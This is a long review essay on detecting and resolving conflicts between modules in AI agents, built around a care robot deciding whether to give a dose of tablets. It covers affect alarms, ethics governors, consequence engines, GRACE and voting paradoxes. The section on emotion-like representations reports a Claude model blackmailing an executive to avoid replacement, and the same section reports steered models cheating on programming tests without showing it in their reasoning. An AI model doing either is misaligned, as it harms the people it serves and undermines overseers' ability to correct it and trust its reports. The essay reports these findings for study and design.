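They also simulated three days in the life of Sara's family. Her stress rose from 3.0 to about 8.1. After they prompted the characters to reflect, the average salience of Sara's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while that of her partner's hardly changed. During the reflection, Sara minimised the conflict. This resembles denial in EMA, so a fall in salience is poor evidence that an agent has resolved a conflict.

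### The case for an alarm

Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that a mind with many needs that works on one thing at a time requires something that can interrupt it. Gratch and Marsella recount his proposal that emotion provides this interruption. Sloman developed a similar idea with the alarms in H-CogAff.

An affect module could be a particularly useful alarm for an agent with many modules because it judges every kind of event by the same criteria. Measures of disagreement usually ignore the stakes. Suppose the robot's modules disagree almost completely about which song the user asked for and only mildly about whether she has had her tablets. Ranking these conflicts by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the modules' probabilities, would put the song first. Adding an affect module's rating of the possible harm would move the tablets to the top.

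EMA's checks are fast only because perception and planning have already done the difficult work and recorded the results. If the planner hasn't worked out that a second dose is harmful, EMA won't detect the threat. And if the robot has already accepted the camera's evidence and recorded that the user took her tablets, appraisal won't reveal that she said otherwise. A cruder alarm like Sloman's, which might react to a raised voice near the medicine cupboard, depends less on the other modules but probably raises more false alarms. With either kind, the agent still needs a separate check for contradictions.

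One objection is that none of this requires affect. In the song example, a designer could get the same ranking by multiplying probability by harm. PsychoAgent's salience is also a number attached to a memory, and its re-ranking would work the same way if the number meant "business priority". Amanlou and colleagues didn't compare salience with an importance score unrelated to emotion, so their experiment can't show that affect adds anything.

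The objection works well against a single score but less well against EMA. A score indicates how much an event matters, while appraisal also covers who caused it and what the agent can do about it. Two equally serious threats can therefore lead to different responses, such as a new plan for one and a call for help for the other. A designer could include the same variables without calling them emotional, and the name makes no difference to the engineering. The extra variables are useful only if they lead to better decisions than a single score, which designers could test by giving both kinds of system the same conflicts.

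### When the alarm biases the agent

Affect can also make an agent worse at handling conflict. Gratch and Marsella report that angry or happy people tend to reason less deeply and rely more on stereotypes, while sad people pay closer attention to the facts. Two experiments from 2026 tested for comparable effects in language-model agents.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that has a planner, an executor, and a decider that judges plans and answers. They changed the agent's internal activity to vary three dimensions of emotion: valence (from unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each ran from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral.

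The planner's share of valid plans was highest at a slightly negative valence of −3, 33.2% higher than in the neutral state. The decider asked for new plans least often at a valence of +6, 23.2% less often than in the neutral state, and the executor changed least. The decider was therefore most willing to keep a plan in a different mood from the one in which the planner produced the most valid plans. This could hide a conflict between them, because a decider in a good mood may accept a plan it would otherwise reject.

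The best setting on each dimension raised the agent's overall success rate by 16.0% to 28.0% relative to neutral. Sun and colleagues found these settings by trying several and picking the best, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. To check that the effects came from emotion, they repeated a logic test after altering randomly chosen internal features instead of emotion-linked ones, and performance varied 70.9% less. This supports the claim that the emotion-linked features matter, but the check used only logic questions and did not test the full agent.

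Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used a gentler method. They had each model imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money over time because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make money over time. A player who starts with the $100 decks has to switch when the penalties arrive, much as an agent should adjust when an outcome contradicts its prediction.

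The emotional scenes had no significant effect on average, but anger mattered in some combinations of model and agent design. One agent based on OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover from a bad first 20 rounds when angry. With a simpler agent design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier but delayed GPT-oss-20b. Anger had no significant effect on scores in rounds 21 to 40 in any of the twelve combinations. An emotional conversation may therefore do little harm to most agents, but a designer can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

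### Emotion-like representations inside language models

An agent can have something like an affect module even if nobody built one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character felt each emotion, then averaged the model's internal activity as it processed the stories for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all emotions gave a vector for each one. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when a user mentioned a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one, although only the number in the sentence was different.

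Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model by adding vectors to its activity while it ran. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, the test used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

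Some of the other vectors are more relevant to conflict. When the researchers reduced "nervous", the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Without this change, it usually showed some ethical concern even when it chose blackmail. This suggests that something like nervousness helps the model detect a conflict between its goal and a norm. Strongly increasing "angry" disrupted the model's planning. It revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

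Steering shows that these representations can change behaviour, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the vectors are closer to learned concepts than to emotions. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and it lasts until the situation has passed. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, whose representations influence its output much as any other part of the context would. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity, though the model can retrieve emotion representations from earlier in the text. Sun and colleagues' results fit this view less well, since steering changed both the quality of the agent's plans and how readily it replaced them. But the researchers set the emotion from outside, and the agent didn't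 produce it by appraising its situation.

The more practical problem for someone building a modular agent is that these representations mix the three jobs. A model's text is also an unreliable guide to what is influencing it. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often. In one example, its written reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

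Recognition and regulation also overlap, because the same vectors respond to the emotions of people in the text and can change the model's own choices. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model may represent fear that belongs to a user or a fictional character, and argues that evidence of the agent's own affect would have to track the agent's history and circumstances. A separate affect module can distinguish the user's emotions from the robot's by recording "she is afraid" as a fact about the user and rating the danger to the robot's goals independently. But if the planner is a language model that reads her words directly, her fear may still influence the plan, bypassing the affect module.

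## How can an ethics module check and overrule a planner?

An affect module can move a possible double dose to the top of the robot's list of problems, but an ethics module determines whether the robot may hand over the tablets. To overrule the planner, the ethics module must receive each proposed action before the robot carries it out and have the authority to block or replace it. Some designs check actions against rules, some simulate an action's effects on the people nearby, and some infer from the facts of the situation which types of action are permitted.

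### Filtering actions with rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor for armed military robots. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the machine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control system and its actuators, and every lethal action has to pass through it.

The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into short statements, such as "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark". It then compares these with a set of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and a set of obligations, which come from the orders alone. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm to civilians is within a limit that rises with the military importance of the target.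 To stay within the limit, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the least harmful combination.

Arkin's group demonstrated this with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it was authorized to attack, and its control system ordered an attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the order and reported the broken rule to the planner, which could then replan. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every release position that would damage either building, and chose one that could still kill the people in the taxi. The governor can therefore approve a harmful action if it is within the limits somebody set.

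These demonstrations confirm that the program applies its rules, but they don't test whether a real drone could supply the right statements. The design assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately and report how certain it is. The weapon data and damage limits were also hypothetical.

Blocking is a sensible default for a weapon, but a care robot has no equally safe default. If the robot withholds tablets the user hasn't yet taken, she misses medicine she needs. Arkin nevertheless told the robotics site Robohub he believed the same framework could apply to service robots. His group had already developed a version, the intervening ethical governor, to help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

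### Simulating the consequences

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a consequence engine that runs alongside the robot's controller and uses simulation instead of fixed rules. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot and everyone nearby, then rates the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground.

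| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous than a fall. A filter with a strict rule against collisions would have blocked the rescue.

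Winfield and colleagues tried this with small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A's consequence engine simulated about 30 possible actions every half second, each to ten seconds ahead. The robots that stood in for people could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. With one other robot heading for the hole, A rescued it in every run by driving close enough to make it turn away. With two robots heading for the hole from the same distance, A saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. That works out to 14 runs in which it saved neither, 16 in which it saved one, and three in which it saved both.

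In many of these runs, A wavered between the two robots until it was too late to reach either. Both were equally close to danger, so the engine gave neither priority. The engine also chose afresh every half second without taking its last choice into account, so nothing kept A moving towards one robot once it had started. A's successes were due to chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time and the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. A then went to that robot and occasionally had time to rescue the other.

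Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This is reasonable if the rule would favour one person over another, but A could have picked a robot at random and kept to its choice. That would have given both robots the same chance and probably saved at least one in most runs. A mainly failed to commit to a choice, which is an ordinary planning problem.

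In the blog post *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and didn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* gives a practical reason for his approach: a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to work out how to build a robot that has duties or virtues. Arkin's governor does encode duties, but only those that somebody has written down. The consequence engine's designers don't have to foresee as much, but they need a better model of people. Robot A assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line, which was accurate enough for these robots but would often be wrong for a distressed person in a kitchen.

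### A small change makes it selfish or aggressive

An ethics module that can predict how people will behave can also help a robot exploit them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a game in which a player has to walk to one of two large buttons on the floor. The correct button earns a reward, and the other brings a penalty. A humanoid robot played a human who had to guess which button was correct, and a second robot that knew the answer acted as the human's assistant.

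The assistant could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point at either one. About once a second, its ethical layer predicted where each action would leave both players, on the assumption that the human goes wherever the assistant points. It then rated the outcome for each player as

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. A player standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and one who is well away from it gets nearly 1. The layer enforced the highest-rated action if the ratings differed by more than 0.2. The table shows the effect of changing the single line of code that determines whose outcome counts.

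| Value to maximise | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The human's outcome | The assistant does nothing | It points to the correct button |
| The assistant's own outcome | It goes to the correct button and blocks her | It goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| The human's outcome, with the sign reversed | It points to the wrong button | It does nothing |

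Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that the risk of someone corrupting an ethics module raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots, including driverless cars. They recommended against letting users adjust ethics settings. They also considered encryption and a check against a secure server, but thought determined hackers could get past both.

The experiment convincingly shows that the same predictions can serve opposite goals, but it doesn't show that a robot would be safer without the ethics module. A planner that predicts people's behaviour to do its job well already has most of what an attacker needs. The separate module adds a short, clearly labelled piece of code that determines whose interests count, which makes the robot easier both to audit and to sabotage.

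Limiting the module to blocking actions only partly protects against corruption, because a corrupted module can still force the assistant to point at the wrong button by blocking the other four actions. Designers therefore need a fallback outside the module's control.

### Reasoning from reasons

Rules and simulations can both produce a verdict without recording which considerations competed. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, makes those considerations explicit. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, start from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. They represent each reason with a default rule,

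P(X) → φ(X)

where P(X) is a type of fact and φ(X) is a type of action. For example, if X is private information, the agent should protect X. A default rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. A priority order determines which rules are stronger, but it is only partial, so some pairs of rules may have no ranking. The approach comes from the philosopher John Horty's work on default logic.

Three modules then work in sequence. The Moral Module takes in an observation o and works out a set of permitted action types, Φ. The Decision-Making Module, which can be almost any existing agent, takes in o and Φ and proposes a concrete action that serves its goals. The Guard checks whether that action belongs to a permitted type:

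Φ = Moral Module(o)

proposal = Decision-Making Module(Φ, o)

action = Guard(proposal, Φ, o)

If the Guard rejects a proposal, the Decision-Making Module has to make another, though the Guard may suggest an alternative. The planner receives the permissions before it chooses, so it can avoid many of the conflicts that Arkin's governor detects only after a choice has been made. GRACE keeps the moral rules separate from the goals, unlike the top layer of the Autonomous Cognitive Entity, which both sets the agent's mission and judges it.

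A Moral Advisor outside the agent, such as a supervisor or an expert committee, reviews the agent's actions. The advisor can report that an action was wrong, what type of action the agent should have taken instead, and why. The Moral Module uses this feedback to add or re-rank rules.

### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant, though they don't intend the example as an endorsement of using AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with the first two rules below.

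| Rule | If | Then | Ranks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Information is private | Protect it | |
| Wishes | The patient expresses a wish | Follow it | Privacy |
| Risk (added later) | Self-harm is foreseeable | Report it | Privacy |

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The wishes rule doesn't apply because he hasn't asked for anything, which leaves only the privacy rule, since his location is private. The Moral Module therefore permits only actions that keep his location private, which rules out telling the emergency services where to find him. The Decision-Making Module does nothing, and the Guard allows this because it reveals no private information. The patient gets no help, even though each module worked as designed.

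The Moral Advisor then gives feedback that the assistant should have reported the risk, because self-harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds the risk rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case, which here was only the privacy rule.

Next, a patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules apply. The risk rule defeats the privacy rule, but its duty to report also conflicts with the patient's wish, and the priority order doesn't rank those two rules. The Moral Module therefore permits both reporting the risk and following the wish, and passes the choice to the Decision-Making Module. The Guard will accept either choice, but if the Decision-Making Module chooses to report, the Guard can still reject a call to a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service.

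This weakens the separation where it matters most. The Moral Module handles the case that the rules can settle, but leaves the dilemma to the module that pursues goals. Jahn and colleagues point out that the Decision-Making Module can estimate the real risk of self-harm and the chance that an intervention would work. Those estimates are useful, but they don't determine how much a patient's autonomy should count against his life. The Decision-Making Module, which may be an opaque neural network, now has to answer that moral question. If a company had trained the assistant to keep patients in therapy, for example, the assistant might respect the patient's wish because reporting would end the conversation.

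The gap also arose from the order in which the cases arrived. If the first patient had asked the assistant not to intervene, the same feedback would also have ranked reporting above the patient's wishes, and the second case would have caused no difficulty. An advisor can add the missing ranking afterwards, but that may be too late for the patient. A safer design would detect that the permitted types exclude each other and refer the choice to a person or to another procedure, such as a vote among moral views.

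The table applies the three mechanisms to the missing tablets.

| Mechanism | What it needs to know | What the robot does | If the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Whether a rule forbids giving a dose that may be the second | Withholds the tablets if one does | Blocks any action that a prohibition covers |
| Consequence engine | How harmful a second dose or a missed dose would be | Takes the action with the least predicted danger to her | May switch back and forth |
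| GRACE | Which facts are reasons, and which rules outrank others | Takes any useful action of a permitted type | Leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module |

### What researchers have tested, and what remains

The therapy case is a worked example, not an experiment. Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, had proposed an earlier version for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards and penalties. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, then built one for a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge whom the robot could push off, or people who have fallen into the water and need rescuing.

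The two duties require different mechanisms. A shield that blocks dangerous moves can keep the robot from pushing anyone, but it can't train the robot to rescue anyone. Dargasz therefore proposed training a separate network for rescues, which the reasoning unit can call on. In initial experiments, the robot learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. However, a rule-based program gave the feedback, and human judges would probably be less consistent.

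Dargasz also describes a robot that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, so it pushes one person off the bridge to save another. She considers this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would disagree, as they do in the footbridge case. An explicit priority order lets people find and challenge the ranking behind such an act, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

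Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE, including one for language models, and are developing a full one. They plan to test how much the moral guidance reduces task performance and increases computation, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, whether it can use advice from real human overseers, and how good its justifications are. It would also be useful to count how often the Moral Module permits incompatible types of action and record what the Decision-Making Module then chooses.

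### The case for separation

Jahn and colleagues argue that most current agents have a "flattening problem", because a single policy handles both goals and moral constraints. If the policy is a neural network, nobody can easily find out why it made a decision. Norms that are only implicit in the policy may fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision also have no specific rule or ranking to contest, and an inspector has to test the whole agent to verify its ethics.

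Some recent evidence supports the worry about brittleness. *HarvestBench* (2026) tested nine language models over 7,201 decisions in which an agent could avoid running over animals if it accepted a drawback, such as using extra fuel. When the researchers removed references to moral behaviour from the initial prompt, the models almost always ran over the animals. Turning off the models' reasoning had a smaller effect in the same direction. A separate module would keep its rules if someone rewrote the planner's prompt, but it would protect animals only if someone had given it a rule about them.

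The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between models' moral judgement and their behaviour widens sharply when they act as autonomous agents. Models that score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure. This is a good reason to check the model's actions instead of relying on its statements about ethics.

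Some evidence also supports using explicit logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have trouble staying formally consistent when they reason about obligations and permissions. A logic program doesn't have this problem, but somebody has to write its rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) investigates whether language models can translate legal texts into prioritised rules like GRACE's, and notes that logical coherence and accurate meaning are hard to achieve. If the translation is wrong, the program can reason correctly from the wrong rules, as can also happen with automatically written planning problems.

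An alternative is to judge an agent by its behavior, whatever its internal structure. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes ten criteria for this, including sensitivity to context, trustworthiness and willingness to accept correction. Its supplement illustrates them with ChatGPT-4o's answers to six scenarios. The model had been given the criteria, however, so the answers show that it could address them on request, which is much easier than meeting them unprompted.

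### Noticing what matters

GRACE can apply its risk rule only after the Moral Module has recognised that self-harm is foreseeable. The patient in the example announces his intention, but another might instead give away his belongings and thank the assistant for everything. If the module doesn't recognise these as warning signs, GRACE won't apply the rule.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of recognition in six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and members of the public answered questions about short moral scenarios, and other members of the public compared the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was worse.

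The researchers then used 12 new scenarios, with less morally loaded language and with the relevant features hidden among irrelevant details. On these, three models did significantly worse than the public, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed the most. By the study's statistical model, raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the earlier scenarios and 41% in the new ones. The models did about as well as people at drawing overall moral conclusions, so their main difficulty seems to be picking out the relevant features.

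The human answers were the best of several for each scenario, so the models faced a harder comparison than they would have with typical answers. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the reversal is a reason for caution about testing an ethics module with neatly prepared cases. Deciding whether Jane may have a second dose is much easier than picking out the empty compartment from an evening of camera images and conversation.

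### From permissions to movements

Even when a moral conclusion is correct, the Guard has to match it to a concrete action. "Protect the patient's location" applies to many sentences the therapy assistant could generate, and a reply that mentions the café beside the park might reveal the location without naming it. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this matching is difficult when outcomes are uncertain, and that the Guard's check may be only probabilistic. If the Guard uses a language model to interpret the proposed action, it may make the same mistakes as the planner, just as the monitors of planning errors may.

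*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes replacing the verdicts "permitted" and "forbidden" with a score for how well an action complies with each norm. This suits a robot that moves continuously, because it can correct itself gradually as it gets too close to someone. It is less suitable for deciding whether to give a double dose, because an action that nearly complies may still give the dose. Adding the scores together would also remove the veto, as in Silicon Coppelia.

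### Ethics inside the planner

A check that comes after planning can only reject or replace what the planner proposes. The abstract of Arkin's original report recommended both suppressing unethical behaviour after the fact and designing ethical constraints into behaviour from the start (quoted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, 2007).

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, provide some evidence on the difference. They used ten text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels each choice for harms such as killing, stealing and deception. They first trained agents by reinforcement to earn points. Separate classifiers then estimated how likely each available choice was to involve a given harm, and the program mixed the two sets of probabilities:

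π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_ethics(a)

α ranges from 0, where the agent alone determines the choice, to 1, where the classifiers alone do. The comparison included an agent with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowered the value of harmful choices throughout the agent's training on the games. The table gives violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

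| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Same agent, classifiers at half weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Same agent, classifiers decide alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |

Adding the classifiers at half weight removed the extra violations, but the agent lost almost half its points. A check added after training can only redirect an agent that has already learned harmful routes. The agent trained with a conscience had nearly as few violations and kept most of its points. It had practised the games while avoiding harmful choices, so it could probably learn routes to the points that didn't need them.

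The comparison isn't quite fair to the late check, because its totals are averages over agents that each had a single target, such as avoiding killing. The half-weight method had lower scores than the conscience for all ten types of violation. The late check was therefore better at reducing a chosen harm, and did so without retraining the agent, but it lowered the agent's point total far more.

The tablet robot could benefit from both. A planner that considers the prohibition early has time to find out whether the dose is due, whereas a last-minute filter can only prevent a double dose. GRACE falls between the two, because its planner receives the current permissions before choosing and can also be given the reasons behind them. The planner would need those reasons to anticipate a prohibition that doesn't apply yet.

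The classifiers also have a switch like the one in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, a setting for each target that makes the program either minimise or maximise the harm in question. Mujtaba and colleagues showed that their method could reverse an agent's earlier ethical training. They present this as useful if the original training had undesirable aims, but an attacker could use it too.

### Adding a conscience to language-model agents

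Mujtaba and colleagues steered only reinforcement-learning agents, but they compared them with agents based on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Adding an ethical statement to the language model's prompt reduced violations from 104 to 97. With or without the statement, it earned about as many points as an agent choosing at random, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents.

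*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 language models as agents in a survival simulation. Each agent could draw on a shared resource, cooperate with others, or take from a forbidden resource that humans needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the forbidden resource, and others changed their behaviour with the circumstances. Many behaved less ethically when resources were scarce. Adding a system that served as an internal moral compass significantly reduced violations and increased cooperation. This is encouraging evidence that an added component can change what a language-model agent does, though the agents faced one clearly marked prohibition and didn't have to discover which resource mattered to people.

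*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes a design closer to Arkin's governor. Its Superego agent runs alongside a language-model agent and intercepts its plan or next action. It can block either one or suggest an alternative that complies with the rules. Users choose which written constitutions apply and how strictly. This lets the system respect different people's values, but it also creates the adjustable ethics settings that Vanderelst and Winfield warned about. In the home-care robot, a designer could let the user choose how much the robot tells her family but not let her change the dose limit.

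## How can a conflict be reconciled once it has been found?

A robot that has found a conflict can override one side, or it can reconcile the two by changing a belief, a plan or a priority. For overriding, the designer ranks the modules in advance, and the higher-ranked one takes effect whenever two clash. This is faster, since looking up a ranking takes almost no time, so it suits a robot that is about to hit a wall. But it discards the losing module's information. If the ethics module always outranks the language module, the tablet robot withholds the dose, and the user's statement that she hasn't had it has no further effect.

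A single ranking also gives modules authority over questions they have little information about. The ethics module may be the right one to make the final decision on what is permitted, but it has no special information about where the tablets are.

### Matching the remedy to the conflict

| Conflict over | Remedy | In the tablet case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Gather evidence that would look different depending on who is right | Look under the table, or read the dispenser's log |
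| Predictions | Compare both with the outcome and revise the model that did worse | She gets up, so the robot stops assuming she will stay seated |
| Actions | Make a new plan that serves both purposes | Bring a cordless phone to her chair |
| Norms | Apply a priority, bargain, or ask a person with the authority to decide | Ask her how much risk she accepts, within limits set in advance |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If the robot treats the dispute over whether she has had her dose as something to bargain over, it might give her half a dose. That would be wrong either way, leaving her with one and a half doses if she had already taken hers and only half if she hadn't. Evidence doesn't resolve a pure conflict of values, because searching the floor cannot establish how much her right to decide about her own medicine should count against the risk to her. But many conflicts over norms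 depend on a disputed fact, so the robot should usually check the facts first.

A robot can use a failed prediction to calculate how far to shift its trust between its modules' models. Suppose the planner's model gave a 10% chance that a person would get up from a chair, and the perception module's model gave 70%. If the person gets up, and the robot trusted the two models equally beforehand, it should now put 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%, of its trust in the perception module's model.

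To resolve a conflict by replanning, a planner needs to know the reasons behind the competing commands. An agent can't obey both "go to the hallway" and "stay beside her", but if the reasons are "reach a pharmacist" and "keep her calm", it may be able to do both. If the interface between modules carries only commands, the planner lacks the information it needs to find a plan that satisfies both reasons.

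### How a majority can contradict itself

Voting seems fairer than ranking the modules because every module's judgment counts. Suppose three modules judge whether the evening dose is due and whether it is safe, and the robot should bring the tablets only if the dose is both due and safe.

| Module | Due? | Safe? | Bring the tablets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perception | No | Yes | No |
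| Ethics | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each module's own answers are consistent. Two of the three modules judge that the dose is due and two judge that it is safe, but only one favours bringing it. Legal scholars had already described this problem in courts, where one majority of judges can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

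*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. The theorem applies to two or more voters who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each voter's judgements are complete (the voter accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the voter also accepts whatever follows from them). No voting rule that meets three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgements also have these properties. The conditions are that the rule works for any combination of such judgements (universal domain), that its result doesn't depend on which voter holds which judgements (anonymity), and that it decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition, in the same way for all of them (systematicity).

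The table is enough to prove this for three modules, if "bring" means "due and safe". Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of votes matters. "Due", "safe" and "don't bring" have two votes each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "bring". But "due" follows from "bring", so the rule must also accept "due", which it has rejected.

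The robot therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Its modules can vote only on the premises, and the robot can derive the conclusion from the results, which breaks systematicity. It would then bring the tablets, although two of the three modules would withhold them. Or the modules can vote only on the conclusion, in which case the robot withholds the tablets without an agreed reason. The reason affects what it does next, because a dose that isn't due can wait until tomorrow, while one that may be unsafe should be checked with a pharmacist. List and Pettit also point out that nothing marks some propositions as the natural premises, so people may disagree about which ones to vote on.

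Weighting votes by competence gives up anonymity. For independent yes-or-no judgements, the standard weight for a module that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the ethics module is right about safety 95% of the time and the other two modules are each right 70% of the time, their weights on that question are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85. "Unsafe" then wins by 2.94 to 1.70, even though the other two modules voted "safe". If "due" still wins its own vote, the robot withholds the tablets because they may be unsafe, which is a consistent and useful result.

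This works because the weights differ by question and the robot derives its conclusion from the premises. If the weights were the same for every question and no module held half the total, any two modules would still outvote the third and the contradiction would return. Setting the weights also requires each module's track record on each kind of question, and the weights overstate the evidence if the modules tend to make the same mistakes.

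List and Pettit's theorem covers only all-or-nothing judgements. Modules that output probabilities don't have to turn them into votes. A weighted average of consistent probability assignments is always consistent, and the robot can then choose an action by comparing expected losses.

### When to ask a question

When the robot combined the camera's evidence with the user's statement by Dempster's rule, it got a probability of 0.63 that she had taken her dose. Suppose a double dose does 100 units of harm, a missed dose does 40, and asking a question costs 2 in time and annoyance. These costs are only illustrative. The expected costs are

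bring: 0.63 × 100 = 63

withhold: 0.37 × 40 = 14.8

ask a perfectly reliable source, then act on the answer: 2

Withholding is much better than bringing, even though it is quite likely to deprive her of a dose she needs. Asking is better still. If the source is right with probability r whether or not she has taken the dose, and the robot acts on the answer, the expected cost of asking is

2 + (1 − r)(63 + 14.8)

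The robot also has to check whether the answer would change its decision. Bringing the tablets is worthwhile only if the probability that she has taken them is below 40/(100 + 40), or about 0.29.

| Reliability of the answer | Probability of "taken" after hearing "not taken" | Expected cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.08 | 5.9 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.16 | 9.8 | Ask |
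| 85% | 0.23 | 13.7 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.30 | 16.8 | Withhold |

The break-even point is a reliability of about 84%. Below about 81%, the robot would withhold the tablets whatever the answer was, so the question would be a waste of time. (That is why the last row uses the cost of withholding plus the cost of the question.)

A false "not taken" is the worse error because it leads to a double dose, while a false "taken" leads to a missed one. Each percentage point of the first error adds 0.63 to the expected loss, and each point of the second adds about 0.15. A forgetful person is most likely to make the first error. Asking her again would add little, because the 0.63 already includes what she said. A dispenser log or a nurse who visited that evening would be a better source.

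The calculation also shows how discarding information through a fixed ranking affects the decision. If the camera always outranked the user, the robot would use the camera's probability of 0.8. The expected loss from withholding the dose would then be 8, and a source with 90% reliability could no longer change the decision, so the robot would withhold the dose without asking anyone. Considering the user's statement as well doesn't justify giving her the tablets, but it does make asking worthwhile.

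### Bargaining between values

Suppose the robot has done all the checking it can and some risk remains. One value favours respecting her decision and another favours avoiding harm. A priority order resolves the conflict if it ranks the two values, but GRACE's order left such a pair unranked. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, have proposed procedures for such cases.

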